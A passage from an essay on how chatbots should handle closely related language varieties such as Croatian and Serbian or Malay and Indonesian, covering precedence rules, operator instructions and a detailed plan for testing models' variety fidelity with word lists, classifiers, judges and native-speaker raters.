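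The published default comes last because it isn't based on anything about the user. OpenAI justifies defaults partly by saying they make a model more predictable. With close varieties, though, a fixed default always fails the same group. Choosing at random would spread the failures across groups, but one person could then get *hiljada* on Monday and *tisuća* on Tuesday. It is better to try shared forms first, when they don't make the reply worse, and to keep the default for words that have no shared form.

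### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose someone who hasn't signed in writes *Napiši slovima: 1000*. The message doesn't request a variety or contain any markers of one, and there are no settings to consult. Steps 1 to 3 determine only the script, which is Latin.

Because the answer is a single word, the model can give both forms: *Tisuća u hrvatskom standardu, hiljada u bosanskom, crnogorskom i srpskom* ("*Tisuća* in the Croatian standard, *hiljada* in the Bosnian, Montenegrin and Serbian"). The word *standard* leaves open whether these are languages or variants. Mowshowitz reports a similar rule in the 2026 Model Spec: the model should answer an ambiguous request in a way that covers all the possibilities if it can.

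The user then writes *Hvala. Napiši kratku poruku kupcu: plaćanje kasni točno tjedan dana* ("Thanks. Write a short message to a customer: the payment is exactly a week late"). *Točno* ("exactly") and *tjedan* ("week") are clear Croatian markers, since someone writing Serbian would normally use *tačno* and *nedelju*. The model should now write Croatian, and if the message spells out the amount owed, it should use *tisuću* without offering the alternative again. It shouldn't remark that the user is Croatian, because the message shows only how the person writes, and they could be a Serb who grew up in Zagreb.

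Next the user asks for a letter to the tax office in Belgrade: *Treba mi i dopis poreznoj upravi u Beogradu*. The word *poreznoj* ("tax") is Croatian too, so a model that applied step 2 mechanically would write the letter in Croatian. But the letter is for a Serbian office, and official texts should generally follow the standard of the place where people will use them. The rule should therefore also tell the model to consider the reader's needs when a text is for someone other than the user and the user hasn't specified its variety.

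Here the model could draft the letter in Serbian, with *poreska* instead of *porezna*, and use Latin script so that the user can check the draft before signing it. It could then add a line in Croatian: *Dopis je na srpskom. Želiš li ga na hrvatskom?* ("The letter is in Serbian. Would you like it in Croatian?") Some Croatians would rather write to Belgrade in Croatian, which the office would understand, and the added line lets them say so before the letter is sent.

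If the model were going to send the letter itself, it should ask first. OpenAI cites sending an email as an example of an action that is hard to reverse and so needs extra care.

Finally, the user asks *A koliko se čeka?* ("And how long is the wait?"), which has no markers. The reply should be in Croatian, because the user's earlier messages still count and the Serbian letter was the model's own text. The 2025 Model Spec has a comparable rule for instructions, under which the model should assume that the earlier context still matters when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject.

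### When to ask

Asking makes sense when the expected cost of a wrong guess is higher than the cost of the question:

probability of a wrong guess × cost of correcting it > cost of answering the question

Suppose a model gets a request that could be Malay or Indonesian. If the people who send such requests reflect the populations of the two countries, about 89% are Indonesian and 11% are Malaysian, so a model that defaults to Indonesian will be wrong about 11% of the time. If users need ten seconds to say which language they want and 40 seconds to get a short reply corrected, wrong guesses waste an average of 4.4 seconds per request, so the model shouldn't ask. For a long report that takes five minutes to read, reject and replace, the average is 33 seconds, so the model should ask.

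The calculation is flawed because it adds up everybody's time without considering who loses it. Guessing on the short request takes 440 seconds in total, all of them from Malaysians, while asking takes 1,000 seconds, ten from each user. A developer who cares about equal treatment should therefore have the model ask somewhat more often than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out any offence at being answered in the wrong variety, which nobody has measured for these languages.

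The model should also ask about the letter, for example "Should the letter be in Croatian or Serbian?" Asking "Are you Croatian or Serbian?" requests the user's nationality, and the answer may lead the model to write the letter in the wrong language. The model should ask only once and keep to the answer. It doesn't need to ask when it can give both words, as with the words for 1000.

### Whether to use location

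Location can be good evidence of whether a message is in Malay or Indonesian. A message with no distinguishing words is much more likely to be Malay if it comes from Kuala Lumpur than if it comes from Jakarta, and using this would correct many of the errors that an Indonesian default causes. But many Indonesians work in Malaysia, so a single *karena* ("because", *kerana* in Malay) should count for more than the country.

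Knowing that a user is in Bosnia reveals very little about which of the country's three official languages they use, and inferring the language from their town would mean guessing their ethnicity from the local majority. Knowing that a user is in Montenegro might show which standard the state uses, but not what the user calls the language.

A reasonable limit would be to use only the user's country, and only when their messages and settings leave the choice open. The product should disclose this to users and let them turn it off. Names should never count, because they suggest religion or ethnicity more than language. Mowshowitz describes similar 2026 guidance on context, under which the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information.

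### After a complaint

A complaint about the variety is an explicit request, so step 1 applies. If a Malaysian objects to an Indonesian reply, the model should apologise briefly and rewrite the reply in Malay. It shouldn't explain how similar the two are, or wait for the user to repeat the question.

Some complaints concern a single word. If a model gives a user in Sarajevo *hljeb* for "bread" and the user replies *Kod nas se kaže kruh* ("Here we say *kruh*"), the model should change only that word. Someone who says *kruh* may not want *tisuća* ("thousand") and *tjedan* ("week") as well, so the model shouldn't switch the whole text to standard Croatian.

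The correction also has to last throughout a long conversation. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may shorten very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts the model still receives. A correction made on the first day of a long project could be lost this way. The software should therefore store the chosen variety separately and supply it with every new message.

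Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model that can't do what the user asks should say so and follow whatever instructions it can. For example, a model with poor Montenegrin could tell the user that its text may contain Serbian forms, which is better than presenting ordinary Belgrade Serbian as Montenegrin.

### What an operator may impose

Operators often have good reasons to require a single language variety. A Croatian bank may want every reply in standard Croatian because its lawyers have approved the terms, and a Malay course shouldn't switch to Indonesian when a student makes a mistake.

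A short instruction can mean two things. An operator in Zagreb who writes "Answer in Croatian" may want to rule out Serbian, or may just not want replies in English. Anthropic's constitution gives a similar example, where an operator asks for formal English only and a user wants French. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz advises operators who want Claude to stay in one language to say that the instruction applies even if users ask for or write in another. Mowshowitz also recommends explaining the reason for a restriction.

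For close varieties, a model should treat the short version of an operator's language instruction as a default, so it can answer a Serbian speaker in Serbian unless the operator has ruled that out. Some operators will find this too generous, but they can change it by adding half a sentence to the instruction. Users usually can't see or change the operator's instructions.

OpenAI gives operators broad latitude because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to be less competitive. That argument is fair for online shops but weak for public services, because people can't choose a different tax office. A Bosnian town that offers its residents a chatbot should have to support all three official languages.

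Even where an operator may refuse a variety, the model should be open about the refusal. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a passage of the constitution that allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining a task, but not to hide that it is declining. The bank's chatbot could tell a customer that it answers only in Croatian here, but it shouldn't pretend not to understand Serbian. An operator also shouldn't be able to make it tell a user that Bosnian doesn't exist.

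### Where to put the rule

The easiest place to put the norm is the system prompt, the text that the software gives the model before the conversation begins. A developer can change it in an afternoon, although it adds a little to the cost of processing every message. The instruction works only as well as the model can control which language variety it uses, and in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, a single opening instruction tended to lose its effect in the weaker models. Repeating it with each message might help, but the study didn't test this.

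A developer could also add a separate language identification program and put its result in the system prompt. Nomoto suggested such a module because Google Translate's detector had an F1 of 0.94 on the 600 Malay and Indonesian sentences, slightly higher than the two native speakers, while ChatGPT scored between 0.73 and 0.79. The module would have to report uncertainty when a sentence is valid in both languages. It probably wouldn't have been enough on its own in 2023, since ChatGPT could already recognise the Malay prompts that it answered in Indonesian. Detectors are also much less reliable for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian.

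Operators who test their prompts only in English may never notice a problem. Vij and colleagues saw replies that mixed languages in every language they tested except English and French.

A user setting is more dependable than automatic detection for people who know the setting exists. It can record things that are hard to detect, such as a preference for Urdu script in someone who types in Latin letters. But Nomoto's objection applies if only Indonesians can rely on automatic detection. An Indonesian could just start typing, while a Malaysian would first have to work out why the replies looked wrong and then search the menus for the setting.

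One option is to ask every new user, including Indonesians, which variety they want. This makes the effort equal, but it does nothing for people who don't sign in, and hundreds of millions would have to answer a question most don't need. Nomoto's proposal to improve detection alongside the setting is better. Both groups would then need the setting about equally often, to override the model's choice.

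Fine-tuning can build the rule into the model, so that it applies without a prompt or setting. Anthropic already uses its constitution this way, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the document a crucial part of training. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added explanations to its rules because Claude had struggled to apply earlier guidelines to new situations. A developer could likewise include the reason for each step, which might help a model with cases the steps don't fully cover, like the Belgrade letter.

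The main difficulty is producing good examples, because speakers would have to write or check answers in each variety. A mistake in the rule would also stay in the model until the next round of training. Fine-tuning Llama models on European Portuguese barely changed the default of the smaller one, but those models learned from text in only one variety. To teach the rule, developers would instead use matching pairs, such as the same question in Malay and in Indonesian, each with an answer in its own variety. Marchisio and colleagues got a model to keep to the user's language by making a small share of its training examples multilingual. This suggests that teaching a model to follow the user's language may be easier than giving it a new default, though nobody seems to have tested that on varieties this close.

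Training a separate model for each variety is the most expensive option. BCMS would need four, and the Montenegrin one would have far less training text than the others. Specialisation can also make a model less flexible. AMALIA, for example, responds poorly to requests for Brazilian Portuguese. Software would also have to route each message to the right model, so the developer would still need the order of precedence. A separate model makes most sense for an institution that always writes in one standard, such as a Croatian ministry.

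For a general chatbot, the best way to teach the rule is probably to fine-tune the model on matched pairs. Users who want something else could change a setting, and operators could use the system prompt. A developer who can't wait for the next round of training can start with the system prompt, provided the model can keep to the requested language variety well enough to follow it.

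## How can a model's behaviour be tested against the norm?

Suppose a developer has told a model to write the variety each user asks for, and otherwise to match the user's own messages. Finding out whether it does so takes several kinds of data. A prompt that includes "Answer in Croatian" can't reveal the default variety, and a single reply can't show whether the model keeps to Croatian over a long conversation. The test therefore needs six parts:

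| Part | What the testers want to know | Data they need |
|---|---|---|
| Default variety | What does the model write when nothing indicates a variety? | Prompts that are correct in every standard |
| Variety control | Does it write the standard the user asks for? | The same prompts with an instruction added |
| Persistence | Does it still do so several replies later? | Conversations with neutral follow-up messages |
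| Script | Does it use the alphabet the user chose? | Prompts in Latin and in Cyrillic |
| Unintended mixing | Does it combine forms that speakers don't combine? | Comparable texts written by people |
| Language status | Does it give the same facts and attributed views in every language? | The same questions in each language, asked repeatedly |

A single overall score would hide some failures, such as AMALIA's trouble with Brazilian Portuguese in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues.

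### Fidelity and marker density

To score the replies, testers have to measure how far each one is in the right variety. A simple measure is fidelity, the share of a reply's markers that belong to the target variety:

fidelity = target markers ÷ (target markers + markers of the other variety)

Suppose a user asks for Croatian, and the model's 100-word reply contains 40 Croatian markers, 5 Serbian markers and 55 shared words. Its fidelity is 40/45, or 89%. Dividing by all 100 words would give only 40%, although the 55 shared words are good Croatian.

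Fidelity alone can be misleading, because a model can score well by avoiding markers. A second model's reply might contain 100 words, with four Croatian markers and no Serbian ones. Its fidelity would be 100%, but the model may have avoided markers by writing "30 ml" wherever a Croatian would have written *žlica* ("spoon"). Testers should therefore also report marker density, the number of markers per 100 words, which is 45 for the first reply and 4 for the second.

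No single marker density is right for every text, so a model's replies are best compared with people's answers to the same prompts. A low density is a fault when the user has asked for Croatian and the reply sounds vague as a result. When nothing indicates which variety to use, a low density may mean that the model is sensibly keeping to shared forms. A reply with no markers has no fidelity score, because the formula divides zero by zero. Testers should count such replies separately, as they will be common in everyday Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters.

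Fidelity resembles a measure called lexical accuracy in *FRMT* (2022), a test of translation into regional varieties of Portuguese and Mandarin. For this measure, *FRMT* uses English sentences from Wikipedia articles on topics such as buses, for which Brazil and Portugal have different words. Lexical accuracy is the number of times a system used the right region's word, divided by the number of times it used either word. The measure covers only 18 pairs of terms for Portuguese and 13 for Mandarin.

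For Mandarin, the researchers accepted the Taiwanese word for "pineapple" in either traditional or simplified characters, so that a system couldn't get credit for vocabulary just by using the right script. Testers can take the same precaution for Serbian by converting Cyrillic replies to Latin letters before counting markers, and scoring the choice of alphabet separately.

A word list for BCMS would need more forms of each word than the Portuguese one. In *FRMT*, matching Portuguese words exactly as written gave nearly the same results as reducing them to their dictionary forms. Croatian nouns change their endings much more, so a list with *tisuća* ("thousand") but not *tisuću* or *tisuće* would miss many markers. Testers should also count each word only once per reply, or a recipe that mentions *kruh* ("bread") twenty times will look much more reliably Croatian than it is.

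Fidelity doesn't measure how good a reply is. In the *FRMT* results, the smaller versions of Google's PaLM model chose regional words better than some specialised translation systems but produced worse translations overall.

### What each grader misses

| Grader | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Anyone can see why a reply lost points | Unlisted words, most grammar, and words whose meaning depends on context |
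| Classifier | Labels thousands of replies cheaply | Single wrong words, and the difference between a shared sentence and a mistake |
| Language model as judge | Can consider grammar and context | Errors that it also regards as normal |
| Native speakers | Know which combinations sound natural | Forms outside their own experience, and slips when they are tired |

Matching words against a list doesn't always show which meaning is intended. *Nedjelja* is "Sunday" in Croatian, but in Montenegrin it can also mean "week". Matching can also mis-score a good explanation. If a model replies that 1000 is *tisuća* in the Croatian standard and *hiljada* in the others, the reply contains one marker from each side and scores 50%. People therefore need to check replies that discuss words or quote someone.

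The lists can also contain mistakes. *FRMT* took its terms from online guides to regional differences and warns that such guides can be wrong or out of date. For Croatian, Fedorova and colleagues note that older speakers still use Serbo-Croatian forms that are no longer in the standard. A strict list would count these forms as Serbian.

A classifier can misjudge a whole text. *Tradutor* (2025), a paper on a system that translates into European Portuguese, corrects for this by also running its classifier on human translations. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of human Croatian texts as Croatian, and 60% of a model's. Dividing 60 by 80 gives the model a score of 75%, which allows for texts the classifier would misjudge whoever wrote them.

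This correction is reasonable if the two sets of texts cover the same subjects and the classifier is fairly good. It can't fix the scores of a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. If a classifier and a chatbot had both learned from the mislabelled Bosnian texts in *HPLT 3.0*, the chatbot would probably score highly for writing Serbian.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. A chatbot and its judge are usually trained on similar web text. If much of the text labelled Malay is Indonesian, both models may treat the Indonesian *karena* ("because") as ordinary Malay, and the judge will miss the errors that the chatbot makes most often. Nobody has measured this for Malay, but all six open-weight models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) favoured Standard American English, even when the user wrote in African American English. Using several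 judges might not help, because they may all favour the dominant variety.

A judge might also give text in a less familiar variety a lower score for quality. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* reports a test of whether models simply took dialect for bad spelling. The test used a noisy version of the Standard German text, in which each word was changed with a probability of 50%. On every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against the dialect than against the noisy text. A judge should therefore score variety and quality separately, since a combined score could hide this kind of bias.

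Testers can check a judge by planting errors. They could take 50 Croatian texts written by people, replace one word in half of them with its Serbian equivalent, and count how many replacements the judge finds and how many untouched texts it flags. They should also plant Croatian words in Serbian texts, because a judge might detect Serbian words in Croatian more easily than the reverse.

### Knowing about a variety and writing it

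Some researchers question models about a variety instead of observing which one the models write. In *ALBA*, Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 questions for testing European Portuguese, 100 of them about language variety. The tasks include identifying a text as European or Brazilian, picking out the words that reveal it, and converting text from one variety to the other. In one question, the model must rewrite the Brazilian sentence *Valeu, cara. A gente leva ele junto* (roughly "Thanks, man. We'll take him along") in equally informal European Portuguese. Other questions are about regional words from places such as the Alentejo and the Azores.

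Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the grades to a 0-to-100 scale. On the variety questions, GPT-5 scored 98.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded its own answers, scored 96.5. The best of the smaller open models, Gemma-3-12B, scored 52.8, followed by AMALIA with 48.3 and Qwen3-8B with 44.8.

Three of these models also took the test by Ferreira and colleagues, which measured what they write:

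| Model | Questions about variety (*ALBA*) | European Portuguese with no instruction | European Portuguese on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.8 | 23.4 | 92.9 |
| AMALIA-9B | 48.3 | 91.2 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 10.4 | 32.7 |

Gemma scored slightly higher than AMALIA on questions about the difference between European and Brazilian Portuguese, yet it wrote mostly Brazilian Portuguese unless told otherwise. Qwen3-8B was only a few points behind AMALIA on the questions but far behind in both writing tests. A quiz about Croatian and Serbian words would therefore be a poor substitute for reading a model's replies.

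The researchers chose their judge more carefully than is usual. Two language experts wrote three answers of differing quality to each of 240 questions and rated all 720. The team used two-thirds of these rated answers to find the best instructions for the judge and the rest to choose between models. Instructions in European Portuguese worked better than English ones. With the best instructions, the judge's grades differed from the experts' by an average of 0.475 points on the five-point scale. A team working on BCMS could likewise try instructions in each standard.

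*ALBA*'s overall scores are a weak measure of variety, though. In one example, a model has to explain the expression "crocodile tears". The experts give full marks to a correct answer in European Portuguese, and 4 out of 5 to an almost identical answer with Brazilian forms such as *carteira de motorista* ("driving licence"). On the converted scale, an answer in the wrong variety can still get 75. That is fair if the main aim is to test whether the model knows the expression, but testing variety requires a separate score.

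### A Hindi grader tried on Urdu

Testers may want to use a grader built for one language on a close relative. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, tried this with Hindi and Urdu. They took an existing program that predicts how people would rate a translation, then trained one copy further on human ratings of English–Hindi translations and another on ratings of English–Urdu translations. They tested each copy on both languages.

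The results were measured with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if the program ranks the translations in the same order as the human raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Translations to be graded | Before further training | Trained on Hindi ratings | Trained on Urdu ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| English to Urdu | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The copy trained on Hindi graded Urdu about as well as the Urdu copy did, but the Urdu copy was much worse at grading Hindi. Ahsan and colleagues take this as evidence against Hindi and Urdu being one language in two scripts. They suggest the imbalance may exist because Urdu vocabulary has spread more into Hindi than the reverse, because the scripts affect the two languages differently, or because the Hindi ratings are better.

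The first column of results supports the last explanation. Training on Urdu ratings didn't improve the program's grading of Urdu, so the Hindi copy only matched a copy that had learned almost nothing. The ratings of English–Urdu translations may be unreliable, as the researchers suggest elsewhere in the paper. Urdu itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because when they trained another copy on ratings of Hindi–Urdu translations, its correlation on such translations rose from 0.35 to 0.48.

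So the experiment is weak evidence about whether Hindi and Urdu are one language, but it shows why any grader needs a separate check against human ratings in each variety. Someone who had checked the Hindi copy only on Hindi, where it reached 0.58, would have trusted its Urdu grades far too much.

### Finding enough speakers

Those ratings can be hard to get, as they were for MALINDO BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in Malay and Indonesian. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical respect, which makes one acceptable and the other unacceptable. A typical pair would be *Buku itu dia beli* ("That book, she bought") and the incorrect *Buku itu dia membeli*, in which the verb has a prefix it shouldn't have. Researchers can check whether a language model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. This tests grammar, which word lists mostly leave out.

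Nomoto, Lestari and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in building a benchmark of linguistic minimal pairs*, compare their work with a Japanese project that took its sentences from 28 articles in a single journal. Studies of Malay and Indonesian syntax were so scarce that the researchers had to search 70 sources in four languages, published between 1976 and 2023, and type some of the sentences by hand. Foreign linguists had written 39 of the 70 sources without a local co-author.

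The Japanese team had also recruited 240 speakers through a crowdsourcing website. No suitable site existed for Malay or Indonesian, so Nomoto and colleagues recruited mainly students at a university in each country. Their participants included 135 native speakers of Malay and 145 of Indonesian, and at least 13 native speakers judged each pair. They told participants to rely on their own intuition, even where it differed from the standard taught at school.

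Participants judged pairs of sentences and could accept the first, the second, both or neither. The researchers kept a pair only if at least 55% of speakers accepted the supposedly good sentence, at least 55% rejected the bad one, and fewer than half saw no difference between them. They kept 174 of the 300 pairs for Malay and 189 for Indonesian. Speakers agreed with the published judgements significantly less often when only foreign linguists had written the source.

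Translating sentence pairs between Malay and Indonesian did work as a shortcut, as speakers confirmed the translated pairs about as often as the originals. This is possible because the two grammars are so alike, but that similarity also limits what the pairs can show about variety control. A model that had learned only from Indonesian could get most of the Malay pairs right. The most useful pairs for testing variety are the exceptions, where a sentence is acceptable in one language and not in the other.

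### Raters who disagree

Native speakers also vary in strictness. In *FRMT*, raters from both regions checked every translation for errors and gave more penalty points for worse ones. Translations by people from the rater's own region received 1.73 points on average, and those by people from the other region received 3.55. But for Portuguese, raters from Portugal gave about 2 points more than Brazilians did, whichever region a translation was meant for. If each group had rated only its own variety, the European translations would have looked worse only because their raters were stricter. Having every group rate some of the same texts makes it possible to correct for this.

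Annotators disagree more when the question is vague. When two people inspected Czech web texts for *HPLT 3.0*, one marked 34% as "unnatural" and the other 1%. "Would you change any word to make this standard Croatian?" is a better question than "Does this sound natural?"

Raters may also use clues that have nothing to do with language. In *Distinguishing Between Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian*, 33 people from the four countries guessed where the writers of social media posts came from, and highlighted about 5,000 passages that helped them. They relied on linguistic evidence in some passages and on knowledge of the world in others. A rater who sees "Zagreb" in a reply may decide that it is Croatian without considering its language, so testers should replace place names and brands with neutral ones. The participants also found Serbian and Croatian texts easier to identify than Bosnian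 and Montenegrin ones, so Bosnian and Montenegrin replies need more raters.

Testers should recruit across regions and communities, because a sample of "BCMS speakers" found online could easily consist mostly of people from Belgrade. In Bosnia, they need Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and in Montenegro, they need both people who call their language Montenegrin and people who call it Serbian. They should ask each volunteer what they call their language and where they grew up.

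Raters from different communities will sometimes disagree for good reason, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement. Suppose 60 people in Bosnia rate a reply that the model calls Bosnian, and 18 of the 20 Bosniaks, 15 of the 20 Serbs and 6 of the 20 Croats find it acceptable. The overall figure of 65% matches none of the groups, and recording the reply as "acceptable" would hide the fact that most of the Croats objected. Testers should keep every rating and publish the three groups' results separately.

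Some published datasets don't record when a text is valid in more than one variety. In *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches* (2025), three linguists could mark a text as "Undetermined" if it was valid in both European and Brazilian Portuguese. But in the final dataset, these texts have their original automatic label, so anyone using it would have to treat them as belonging to one variety.

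Some disagreement among raters should not be kept. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) distinguishes real ambiguity in a text from problems such as fatigue or poor scheduling. One way to tell them apart is to show each rater a few items twice. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), one person rated the mood of 97,291 Croatian tweets, including 13,290 of them twice. Their first and second ratings agreed at 0.781, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A Croat in Mostar who rejects the same reply both times probably holds a considered view, but if the answer changes, the rater may be tired or the question unclear.

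People can also disagree about labels rather than texts. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that volunteers had given conflicting labels to only 3.2% of the web lines that more than one person had checked. For 746 of the 2,043 lines with exactly two labels, one person had chosen Modern Standard Arabic and another the label for Arabic as a whole. The two volunteers may well have read the line the same way. A BCMS test should therefore have separate questions about the wording of a reply and the name of its language.

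### A test plan for BCMS

The following plan would suit a team of two or three people with a modest budget for writers and raters.

The team needs 100 conversations, each with four user messages. One speaker from each country checks that every message is correct in that country's standard. Many drafts will fail this check, so the team should start with about 150. The topics should prompt the model to use words that differ between the standards. For example, *Koliko često treba podmazati lanac na biciklu?* ("How often should I oil a bicycle chain?") invites an answer with the word for "week", which is *tjedan* in Croatian and usually *nedelja* or *sedmica* in Serbian.

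Sixty conversations should contain no hint of place. Another 20 should mention Zagreb and 20 Belgrade, to test whether the topic can override the user's choice. *FRMT* found no significant effect of this kind overall, but one system switched to a European Portuguese spelling in text meant for Brazil when the English original mentioned Lisbon or Portugal.

**Conditions.** The model gets each conversation nine times:

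- once with no instruction;
- four times with a request in the first message to answer in Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin or Serbian;
- four times with no request, but with an extra opening sentence whose wording is clearly Croatian, Bosnian, Serbian in Latin letters or Serbian in Cyrillic.

This produces 900 conversations and 3,600 replies. The team should use the settings that ordinary users get, including any random choice of words.

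For comparison, two writers per standard each answer 25 of the opening messages, which gives 200 texts. These show how many markers people use and how often they mix forms.

The team can build its word list from the Twitter study's published list of *e* and *je* spellings, adding nouns, months and verbs with all their endings. *Mlijeko* ("milk") should count as shared between Croatian and Serbian because the Serbian standard accepts it, but a reply that uses both *mleko* and *mlijeko* is mixing. Bosnian needs one score against Croatian, where *hemija* ("chemistry") is a Bosnian marker, and another against Serbian, where *kuhati* ("to cook") is one. Montenegrin has too few markers for a reliable score against ijekavian Serbian, so the team should score it only against Croatian and have speakers judge the rest.

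The team recruits eight speakers from each of seven groups: Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs in Bosnia, Croats in Croatia, Serbs in Serbia, people in Montenegro who call their language Montenegrin, and people in Montenegro who call it Serbian. Each person rates 20 texts in their own standard and 20 in another, then sees five of them again. People wrote a quarter of the texts. At two minutes per text, this takes an hour and a half per person and 84 hours in all. Eight people per group are enough to detect a large difference between groups but not a small one.

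The team writes ten questions about the languages' status, such as "Is Bosnian a real language?", and asks each one five times in English, Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and both scripts of Serbian, for 300 answers. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) used a similar design, with five runs of questions about disputed history in several languages. It measured consistency by whether a model kept giving the same "yes" or "no". That isn't enough here, because a model that always replied "Yes, they are one language" would be perfectly consistent. The team should instead list the facts and attributed views that each answer needs, and check which ones are missing.

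| Part | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Default variety | Markers in the 60 neutral conversations with no instruction | The developer has published no default, or the model writes a different one |
| Variety control | Fidelity and density, compared with people's texts | Fidelity more than 5 points lower, or density less than half, in any standard |
| Equal treatment | Gap between model and people in each standard | The gap in one standard is over 10 points larger than in another |
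| Persistence | Fidelity of the first and fourth replies | A fall of more than 5 points |
| Script | Conversations with a sentence in the wrong alphabet | More than 2 in 100 |
| Unintended mixing | Replies with markers from both sides | Over 5 points more common than in people's texts |
| Speakers' ratings | Acceptance of replies in the rater's own standard | In any group, more than 15 points below acceptance of people's texts |
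| Language status | Required points in each answer | A point appears in at least four of five runs in one language and at most one of five in another, or the model takes a side |

These limits are matters of judgement, so the team should publish them before running the test. The speakers' limit is loose because the groups are small.

If a model fails in 10 of 100 conversations, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The team should calculate this range from whole conversations rather than single replies, because an early mistake in a conversation's four replies can lead to others. If a limit falls inside the range, the team should report the result as unclear and write more conversations.

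It should also keep about 30 of the conversations private. Developers can train on the published ones, so a model might learn to write *tjedan* in answers about bicycle chains and still write *nedelja* everywhere else.
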